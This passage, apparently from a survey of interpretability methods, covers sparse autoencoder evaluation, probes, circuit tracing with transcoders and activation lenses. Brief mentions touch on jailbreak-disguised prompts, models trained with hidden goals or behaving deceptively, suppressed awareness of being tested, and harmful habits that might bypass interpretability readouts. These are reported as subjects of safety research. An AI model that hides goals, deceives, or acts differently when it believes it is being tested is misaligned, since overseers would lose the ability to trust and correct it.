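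However, random passages are an easy test. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied an entry in a Gemma-2-9B dictionary labelled as mentions of living rooms. On English sentences, it detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) When the group translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the entry did not fire on the French phrase. The label was correct for English but would mislead anyone who took it to describe the concept in any language. Useful entries can also have the wrong label. One entry picked out places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

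An average label score can also hide important entries that are uninterpretable. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe an extreme case in which most of a dictionary's entries each detect one two-word phrase, while a few uninterpretable entries do all the reconstruction. This dictionary would still have an excellent average score, so they recommend also weighting each entry's score by how often the entry fires.

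### Random baselines

An accurate label may describe something that the model never had to learn. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on the randomized models. A language model labelled 100 entries from each SAE and used the labels to judge whether marked tokens activated the entry. Labels from the random versions of the smallest model scored lower than those from the trained version, but in the largest model the scores overlapped.

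A control experiment suggests why. When Heap's group gave every token a new random embedding each time it occurred, label accuracy fell almost to chance. With consistent embeddings, even a random transformer keeps different words apart, so an SAE can find entries that fire on a single word, and a label naming that word is correct. To detect differences that label accuracy misses, the group also measured how widely each entry's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew towards the later layers of the trained models, while entries from the random models mostly stayed tied to one token or a few.

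Korznikov's group kept the trained model and made part of the dictionary random instead. If standard scores depend on learning the right directions, the scores should get much worse. In the "frozen decoder" version, the directions stay at their random starting values and only the rest of the SAE learns. In the "frozen encoder" version, the weights that determine what each entry responds to stay random. The "soft-frozen decoder" can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction.

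The group trained every version on 500 million tokens. Besides reconstruction and labels, they ran two tests from SAEBench. In sparse probing, the researcher picks the one entry that best separates examples of a concept from other examples, such as positive from negative reviews, and measures its accuracy. In causal editing, the researcher changes entries so that the model places Paris in Japan, for instance, and checks that it still thinks Parisians speak French. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 active entries per token:

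| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one entry | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Label accuracy was 0.88 for the soft-frozen version, against 0.90 for the fully trained one.

No single baseline matches the fully trained SAEs on every score, so the group's conclusion that the baselines match them is somewhat too strong. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing, and the soft-frozen one comes closest on editing. Across two models and three layers, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance and in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing. Training the directions usually helps, but surprisingly little. On probing, where guessing scores 0.5, the trained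 SAE scores 0.72 and the frozen decoder scores 0.69. A dictionary of 73,728 random directions is large enough that some will correlate with almost any concept the model represents.

The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in a new direction, and the encoder is free to learn. But when the group raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which leaves room for a new component of only 0.31, the probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. The group describes its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves. It recommends training all three baselines alongside any new SAE and reporting the gap on each score.

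### Dead salmons

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends this advice to the whole field. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested a very large number of locations without correcting for chance correlations.

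The paper reproduces the effect with BERT, an older language model, after randomising all its weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, several components of the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. A standard statistical correction would remove the correlations, but it would not remove an effect that is far above chance and no larger than in a random network. Heap's group found such an effect for label scores.

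The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher who reports that a dictionary entry represents harmful intent has fitted a simplified model to a limited record of the network's activity. The researcher should state which questions the simplified model is meant to answer, how uncertain it is, and which alternative it beats. A fully random network is one alternative. Researchers can also randomise a single block or use a partly trained version of the same network to test more specific explanations of where a result comes from.

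Better statistics cannot fix non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit the observations equally well. Collecting more of the same observations will not show which is right. For SAEs and probes, the paper recommends narrowing the range of allowed explanations, for example by limiting their complexity. Experiments that remove components need more targeted interventions instead, because several pathways in a network may each be enough to produce the same behaviour.

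### A second training run

Retraining an SAE from a different random seed directly tests for non-identifiability. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for an MLP block in Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 entries. Only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. They found similar instability in three language models and several types of SAE. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. TopK was the best type on Korznikov's artificial data, so that success may be weak evidence of how well it works on real activations. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break down activations, but not a complete list of the features a model "truly" uses.

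The unstable 70% are not all noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated for each feature the probability that a similar one would appear in another run. Stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable ones contributed little individually and mostly fired on rare surface patterns in the text. Using artificial data, the group showed that different runs can find the same low-dimensional subspace but divide it into different directions. For example, two SAEs could both cover the plane containing the circle of weekdays described earlier, but with their entries at different angles, so that no entry in one matched an entry in the other.

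Anyone basing a claim on a particular entry should therefore check that it, or at least a group of entries covering the same subspace, reappears in a second training run. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that an entry can reappear and still have the wrong label. Absorption, for example, results from the training loss, so a second run with the same loss can easily repeat it.

### Competing with a linear probe

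These tests all evaluate the dictionary itself. Researchers can also try it on a practical task to see whether it helps with something people want and how it compares with methods that need no dictionary. Kantamneni's group chose probing because researchers already use it to detect concepts, and because a small set of meaningful entries should help when training data are poor.

They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising ungrammatical sentences or front-page headlines. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 dictionary entries whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on the original activations, including logistic regression, which fits a single direction. To avoid choosing the best method after seeing the test results, they imagined a practitioner who tries every method and keeps the one with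 the best validation score. They then checked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved results on new test data.

With plenty of balanced data on Gemma-2-9B, the practitioner would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would fall slightly. SAE probes did not help with scarce or unbalanced data either. They did no better than logistic regression when the group flipped some training labels, and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts, as in the French living-room example.

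An earlier study by Anthropic researchers found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. That study combined information from all the tokens in a prompt, while Kantamneni's main experiments used only the last token. When Kantamneni's group combined tokens too, the share of tasks on which SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the baselines also had a good way of combining tokens. Apparent advantages for SAEs shrank against stronger baselines often enough that the group wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that "we were initially tricked by promising results for SAEs".

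Smith's group at Google DeepMind reached a similar result in March 2025 on a task closer to safety work, detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained on about 4,000 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks (wording designed to get past a model's safeguards), and tested on different datasets with jailbreaks absent from training. A linear probe on the residual stream had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the new data. A probe on the best single SAE entry could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 entries could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new data, where the group had expected SAEs to have an advantage. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

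Part of the problem was that the SAE discarded useful information. When the group trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, its AUC fell by only 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on the new data. The group also suggests that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, or that the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly. The SAE may also represent misleading patterns in the training data just as well as the relevant ones. Better training could fix only some of these problems.

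SAEs have done poorly at steering too. Lamsiyah's group cite a benchmark that tests whether steering can make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. Steering with the difference between average activations scored 84.5, while the equivalent method on SAE features scored 42.3. The two settings used different layers, so the gap cannot be attributed to the SAE alone.

Comparing a dictionary's performance with a probe's cannot prove whether the dictionary's entries are features the model uses. Kantamneni's group acknowledge that even a perfect list of the model's features might give a probe only a mild advantage, so an accurate dictionary could still lose. An entry can also predict well without being something the model uses, so a better score would not prove that the entries are real.

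### Looking for concepts nobody specified

A linear probe needs labelled examples of a concept someone has already thought of. The main argument for SAEs is that they can suggest concepts nobody was looking for. Nanda, who worked on both of the 2025 probing studies, now considers SAEs "actually pretty great" for generating unexpected hypotheses, but worse than probes and steering vectors once the concept is known.

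In both studies, SAE entries helped reveal flaws in the datasets. When Smith's group inspected the entries that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, one seemed to detect question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The group cleaned the data before comparing the SAE with a linear probe, so the SAE had in effect contributed to the probe's better result. Kantamneni's group found an entry that fired on ungrammatical sentences and often disagreed with the labels in an established grammar dataset. By the majority vote of three language models, 25% of the dataset's labels were wrong.

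But these discoveries did not strictly require an SAE. Kantamneni's group found many of the same grammar errors with logistic regression. In another dataset, an SAE entry had shown that AI-written texts tended to end in a full stop. When the group ran an ordinary probe for that dataset over 2.8 million tokens of general text, the probe responded most strongly to punctuation. The SAE still has practical advantages. It divides the difference between two datasets into several entries that can be investigated separately, whereas a probe gives only one direction. Public websites also already have labels for the entries of popular dictionaries.

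The survey by Lamsiyah's group supports this use of SAEs, within limits. They distinguish recovering a model's true features from labelling them correctly, identifying the mechanism the model uses, and being useful for a task, and argue that success at one does not imply success at another. For example, a claim about mechanism needs interventions that control for reconstruction error and alternative pathways. A surprising dictionary entry is therefore a reason to investigate, but the absence of one is very weak evidence, since another training run may well have produced different entries.

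Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, check an entry by multiplying its direction by the model's unembedding matrix, which shows the output tokens that the entry makes more likely. This check needs neither example texts nor a language model to write labels. An entry in the later part of Gemma-2-9B, for example, promotes "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust". They call an entry semantic if its top tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and its effect is concentrated on few tokens.

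On average across layers, 24% of entries passed in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost none passed in the early layers and more than half did in the last. The exact share depends on Liu and Deng's thresholds, which were the median of each measure at one layer, so at most half of that layer's entries could pass. The pattern across layers hardly changed when they moved the thresholds.

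They also tested the effect in the running model by removing one semantic entry at a time and measuring the change in the score of its top token. They then did the same with a non-semantic entry of equal strength. The semantic entry had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the setting. The median changes were 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic entries and 0.02 to 0.13 for non-semantic entries. Some entries therefore have specific effects that are predictable from the weights. This supports taking leads from a dictionary seriously, but only for a minority of entries in most layers. The rest may still be meaningful. For example, they may influence where the next layer attends, which a list of output tokens cannot show. The comparison used entries from the same dictionary, so it does not replace a random baseline.

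### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Smith's group ended their March 2025 report by giving SAE research a lower priority. They thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, though they did not consider them useless. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* extended this reassessment to the team's whole strategy. The team had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error. Looking back, they could not say how useful a lower error was, and felt they had learned far more from the tests on practical tasks.

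They now begin with a long-term safety goal and choose a "proxy task", a measurable problem on current models that should indicate progress towards it. They try simple methods such as prompting, probing and steering first, and more complex ones only if those fail. Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. A steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts worked best, and SAEs did not beat it. The team changed their approach partly because of the evidence on SAEs, but they also argue that newer models show much more interesting behaviour to study, and that complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach.

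In the comments under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a reader addressed as Richard objected to choosing research by its expected impact within about ten years. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that a field that demands such predictions will discourage the work that leads to breakthroughs. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. A long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability welcomed the change in approach but called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that the pragmatic approach and the ambition to understand networks completely each get something important right and miss something else.

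*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes an objection that applies directly to the probing studies. Interpretability methods take many resources, and the pragmatic approach compares them with methods that need fewer and make no attempt to explain the model. Work that wins this comparison will survive, even if other work produced more understanding. Google DeepMind partly anticipates this objection in its post, arguing that a proxy task can measure understanding itself. In one task, researchers train a hidden goal into a model and ask colleagues to find it. In another, a researcher who claims to know why a model behaves deceptively has to find a minimal change to the prompt that stops the deception.

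## Tracing how features combine to produce an answer

A list of active features shows what a model represents, but not how it gets from a prompt to an answer. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Anthropic's small closed model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". Suppose features for Dallas, Texas, capitals and Austin are all active. The model may have inferred that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. Or it may have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, in which case the Texas feature is active without affecting the answer. To tell which happened, a researcher needs to know which features cause which others to activate.

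Circuit tracing estimates how features combine to produce an answer. It generates an attribution graph, a diagram of how strongly the features active on one prompt influenced each other and the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Training transcoders

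SAE features are hard to trace through an MLP block. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that each feature is typically a combination of very many neurons. Each neuron is nonlinear, so the effect of one feature on the next depends on what else is active.

A transcoder avoids the problem by replacing the MLP block. It has the same encoder-decoder structure as an SAE, but it takes the block's input and produces a prediction *ŷ* of the block's output *y*, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. Training minimises ‖*y* − *ŷ*‖² plus a sparsity penalty, so a few active features approximate the output that thousands of neurons compute.

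A per-layer transcoder is trained to reproduce the output of one MLP block, so researchers train one for each layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one, with a separate output direction for each. The predicted output at any layer is the sum of contributions from features at that layer and all earlier layers. Ameisen's group trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. For open-weight models, they estimate that training would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU for Gemma 2 2B and about 3,800 hours for Gemma 2 9B.

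Cross-layer transcoders give simpler graphs than per-layer ones because models often strengthen the same feature over many layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features at the first layer. The average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

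However, the same shortcut can hide steps that the model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this on a small model that computes a logical formula in known steps. The cross-layer transcoder could match the model's behaviour while representing a computation of several steps as a sum of single-step ones, and the sparsity penalty encourages this. In the version Ameisen's group used, the penalty depends on the combined length of all of a feature's output directions. Two directions of length 1 count as √2, or about 1.41, if they belong to the same feature, but as 2 if they belong to separate features. The penalty is therefore lower when an early feature writes the final result directly than when the transcoder activates another feature for the intermediate step. A graph could show Dallas leading straight to Austin even if the model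 had gone through Texas.

### Building and pruning the graph

Swapping every MLP block for its transcoder gives a replacement model, which is a rough copy of the original because small errors build up from layer to layer. The test prompts were all ones where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. On these prompts, the best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same token as the original 50% of the time.

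To study one prompt, researchers correct the replacement model so that its output matches the original's exactly. They run the original model on the prompt, record the transcoder's error at each layer and position, and add these errors back as constants. They also freeze the attention patterns (how strongly each head copies from each position) and the factors by which the model rescales the stream. The corrected model may still compute the output differently from the original.

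After this freezing, only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers separate one feature from the next. The direct effect of a source feature *s* on a target feature *t* is

effect of *s* on *t* = (activation of *s*) × (weight from *s* to *t*)

To compute the weight, researchers start with the direction that *s* writes, follow it along every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, and take the dot product of the result with the direction that *t* reads. All the effects on *t* add up to its total input, and *t* becomes active only if that input exceeds a threshold.

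The graph has a node for each token, active feature, reconstruction error and candidate output word, and an edge for each effect of one node on another. A short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune the graph, Ameisen's group ignore the signs of the effects and convert each node's inputs into shares that add up to 1. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the path's influence on the output. They keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what is left. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. Finally, they group features with similar roles by hand.

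A pruned graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. As long as attention stays frozen, the way the graph is built nearly guarantees that its predictions about one feature's direct effect on the next will hold. The informative predictions are about effects at least two steps away, especially effects on the model's final answer.

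### From Dallas to Austin

The table gives a small graph for the Dallas prompt, with invented numbers. The "Say Austin" feature makes the word "Austin" more likely and is active only if its total input is above 4.

| From | To | Activation × weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas | 2 × 1.5 | 3 |
| capital | say a capital | 2 × 1 | 2 |
| Texas | say Austin | 3 × 1 | 3 |
| say a capital | say Austin | 2 × 1 | 2 |
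| say Austin | the output "Austin" | 5 × 1 | 5 |
| Dallas | the output "Austin" | 2 × 0.5 | 1 |

"Say Austin" receives 3 + 2 = 5 and becomes active, and the output "Austin" gets a score of 5 + 1 = 6. The last row is a shortcut that skips Texas. Texas supplies 3/5 of the input to "say Austin", which supplies 5/6 of the score, so the influence of Texas is 3/5 × 5/6 = 1/2.

If the graph is right, setting Texas to zero would leave "say Austin" with an input of only 2, which is below its threshold, and the score for "Austin" would fall from 6 to 1. "Say a capital" would not change. If the researcher also activated a California feature at 3, with the same weights leading to "say Sacramento", then "say Sacramento" would receive 3 + 2 = 5 and "Sacramento" would beat "Austin" by 5 to 1. If the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state should make no difference.

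Lindsey's group ran these experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku after settling on how to label and group the features. They suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value, because setting them to zero often has too little effect. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

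These results are good evidence that the model represents the state as an intermediate step on this prompt. The real graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model combines the two-step route with a shortcut. Some swaps to places other than US states needed stronger interventions, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into this computation.

### Where the graphs fall short

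Lindsey's group estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases, which include the model planning rhymes in poems, were therefore selected from the successes. Even in these cases, the findings cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

Error nodes are one reason tracing fails. They influence other nodes, but the graph doesn't show where they come from. For one prompt about patent examiners, tested on the 18-layer model, about 80% of the input to the most influential nodes came from features or tokens rather than errors, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt. With per-layer transcoders, the figures were 78% and 37%. Errors are a bigger problem when the text is unusual. Haiku refused a malware request with scrambled spelling, but almost every node on the scrambled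 words was an error, so the researchers could not trace the cause of the refusal.

Freezing attention also leaves out why the model attended to a particular position. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" caused this, but not why the model copied from that position. The reason is presumably that the word "Aunt" came before it. Similarly, when Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces its choice of B to a feature on that option but omits how the model knew that 1945 was right.

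Later work partly fills this gap by finding pairs of features that raise or lower a head's attention to a position. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers used this approach on 129 questions with two possible answers. Haiku answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the prompt also stated a harmful intention. Features that detect harm interacted with refusal features to reduce attention to the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

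The graphs also show only active features, although inactive ones can matter. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain Haiku's answer about Michael Jordan, researchers had to compare that prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, for which the "can't answer" features stayed active.

Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions by comparing one feature's influence on another in the graph with the measured effect of removing the first feature. Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation was 0.72. In a broader test, they made the same change inside the replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the similarity fell over further layers. Claims about long chains of features therefore need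 more checking than claims about neighbouring features.

### Checking the method on a known mechanism

For most behaviours, nobody knows the true mechanism, so a graph cannot be checked against it. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* studies a behaviour whose mechanism is partly known, which is how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Hanna, Liu and Variengien found in 2023 that certain MLP neurons suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it.

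Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on 100 million tokens. The resulting replacement model had a token accuracy of 59%. The researchers built a graph for the 1711 sentence, picked out its most influential features, and tested them on sentences with other starting years.

The method recovered the general behaviour without the original study's specialised experiments. The strongest feature behind the answer "18" is active before later years in passages full of dates, including one year in Roman numerals. Other features promote later years and suppress earlier ones.

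But the match with the known mechanism was only partial. The effect of the original neurons depended on the starting year, whereas Goodfire's strongest feature promoted years above 60 almost regardless of it, so it could favour 1762 as the end of a war that began in 1790. One feature contributed only when the starting year was between 1706 and 1714, and another only when it was 1711. An influential feature promoted small numbers and suppressed large ones, the opposite of what the task requires. Goodfire also found a feature that promotes even numbers after odd ones and is active in phrases such as "pros and cons", which suggests that it represents opposites more generally.

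Some of these differences may come from the comparison itself. Goodfire chose its features from one sentence and measured each feature's effect on the output in isolation, while Hanna's group combined results from many sentences. The method worked on an open-weight model, but the features it found do not amount to the same mechanism. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, lists other implementations for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that also takes images.

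### Weights that hold for every prompt

An attribution graph describes one prompt, and its features may not appear in the graph for a similar one. Ameisen's group wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. A general account would use weights between features that don't depend on the prompt. Part of each connection, called the virtual weight, is fixed in this way. It is the dot product of the direction one feature writes and the direction a later feature reads.

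But overlapping directions produce weights even between unrelated features. In the earlier example of a three-entry dictionary, "French" had the direction (1, 0) and "program code" had (−0.6, −0.8), so their dot product is −0.6. A feature that writes the French direction would have a weight of −0.6 to any later feature that reads the code direction, whether or not the connection helps the model. Interference weights are such connections that have no useful effect or make the model's predictions worse.

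Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found clear examples of interference weights in a one-layer transformer they trained on English text and code. The model has 2.9 million parameters and about 331 million virtual weights between its tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. When it completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", it has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so whenever this weight has any effect, it makes the prediction worse.

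The researchers measured two properties of each weight. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the output probabilities, and its helpfulness is how much the prediction error rises when they remove it. A weight's size predicted neither property well. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the error by only about 0.01 nats, compared with a loss of about 3.3 nats at the end of training. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 nats.

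Too many useful weights remain for this to give a simple description of the model. In a random sample, 47.6% were helpful on average, which implies tens of millions of helpful weights even under a stricter statistical test. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take an estimated 2.4% of the weights. That is still about 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model, and the estimate ignores the combined effect of removing many weights. Turner and colleagues doubt that a better way of ranking weights would help much. They think describing the model in different units is more promising, since their transcoder still contained polysemantic features.

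Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from complete decomposition as its main goal. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team now concentrates more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Virtual weights can still help with the narrower problem of choosing which feature to steer. To reduce interference, researchers multiply each weight by a measure of how strongly the two features it connects are active together in real text. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers used these adjusted weights to compare two features that both fire on "green" and promote green-related words. Both are active when a model answers a question about the colour of grass, but only one of them changes the answer when suppressed, from "Green" to "Red". That feature connects to later features for naming colours. The other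 connects mostly to features for numerical colour codes, and suppressing it changes the model's answer when asked for the code for green.

The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a particular prompt when suppressed, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features by how likely each was to have this effect. A score of 0 means that it always ranked the correct feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

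| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Passages that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Passages and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Passages and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The passages that researchers normally use to label a feature were barely better than guessing. Connections helped more than promoted words did, but the test covered only ten groups, and a score of 0.355 is far from reliable. A researcher could use the connections to decide which features to try first, but would still have to steer each one to see what it does.

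## Reading activations as words

An SAE or an attribution graph is only as readable as its feature labels, which researchers have to work out from examples. Other tools turn an activation directly into text. The simplest, called lenses, apply a fixed formula to the activation and return a ranked list of tokens. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and activation oracles use a second language model to describe the activation in sentences. These descriptions can express more than a list of tokens, but they can also be false.

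### The logit lens

The logit lens takes an activation *h* from an earlier layer and applies the model's last step to it, rescaling it and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix *U*, as if the layers in between did not exist:

logit lens(*h*) = softmax(*U* · norm(*h*))

Here "norm" is the rescaling, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The method needs no training and works reasonably well in late layers, where few blocks remain to change the stream, but its output in early layers is mostly nonsense. A model can represent the same concept along different directions at different depths, and the unembedding fits only the directions used at the end.

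*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) shows this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic. To name the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, the model has to get from the description to "Mars" and then to "red". The logit lens listed both words in the later layers. In layers before 58% of the model's depth, it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

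The tuned lens, an older attempt at a correction, trains a linear map and an offset for each layer so that its predictions match the model's final output. This training helps it predict the answer but makes it poor at showing the intermediate steps. On the Mars question, it gave "red" instead of the planet from 38% of the way through the model. Nanda's explanation is that a map fitted this way learns whatever usually follows from an activation, including conclusions the model has not yet computed.

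### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and Sofroniew's group introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. In this case, it records how much each number in the final residual stream changes when one makes a tiny change to each number at an earlier layer. For each layer ℓ, the group averaged these tables:

*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)

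The average covers every position *t* in a text, every position *t*′ from *t* onwards, and 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, sampled from material similar to the model's training data. The result is one matrix per layer, which the readout formula inserts before the usual last step:

J-lens(*h*) = softmax(*U* · norm(*J*(ℓ) *h*))

If *J* were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

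Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stream has two entries, and that the unembedding uses the first as the score for "Venus" and the second as the score for "Mars". A middle layer's activation is (1, 0), so the logit lens gives "Venus". Later layers leave the first entry unchanged and add a multiple of it to the second. The multiple is five in one text and three in another, so the average is four. *J* therefore turns (1, 0) into (1, 4), and the J-lens gives "Mars".

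Averaging over many texts matters because a single Jacobian mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with effects specific to one prompt. Including later positions matters because the model may not mention a concept until several words later. The method works under fairly varied settings. Ten texts were enough to beat the other two lenses, and for Sonnet 4.5 the group measured effects on the second-to-last layer because the last one sometimes added noise.

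Gurnee and Sofroniew's group compared the lenses on six kinds of prompt, each with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered the concept most reliably on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. On multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the direction given by either of the other lenses. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token at most layers of the model, as one would expect of a tool that shows intermediate steps.

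### The J-space

Each row of *U* · *J*(ℓ) is a direction for one token, called a J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a sum of enough J-lens vectors can reproduce almost any activation. The group therefore defines the J-space as the set of points that combine a small number *k* of J-lens vectors with nonnegative weights. They usually set *k* to at most 25, roughly the number they found meaningfully active at once. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in the J-space. These components never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations.

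That small component has a large effect on what the model reports. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens just before the answer. They swapped the activation's components along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors, and the model answered "Rugby". To test whether any direction related to the concept would work, they computed a vector for each concept from the activations before replies to "Tell me about" that concept. A median of only 6–7% of this vector's variance lay in the J-space. Swapping this part brought the new concept into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the much larger remainder, scaled to the same size.

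The J-lens can also show calculations that the model doesn't write in its output. In one experiment, the model had to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while evaluating 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens gave "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", and finally the next fragment to copy.

But a model can use information without placing it in the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked to predict the next word of a past-tense passage, it chose a verb in the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the J-lens. The word did appear when the model was asked when the events took place. A word's absence from the readout is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using the information. The group believes that well-practised, automatic processing largely bypasses the J-space, and that a harmful habit could too if training had reinforced it enough.

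Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the J-space to the small part of brain activity that people can describe, control and reason with. In global workspace theory, this information is available to many specialised processes at once. The comparison is about function, and the researchers take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

### Longer words and earlier layers

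Each J-lens vector corresponds to one token, so the lens has no single entry for words that span several tokens, such as "blackmail" or "photosynthesis". On a transcript involving blackmail, it returned "black", and a reader had to guess the rest. The output is also an unordered collection, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear with no indication of how the model relates them. The researchers could not make sense of some readouts.

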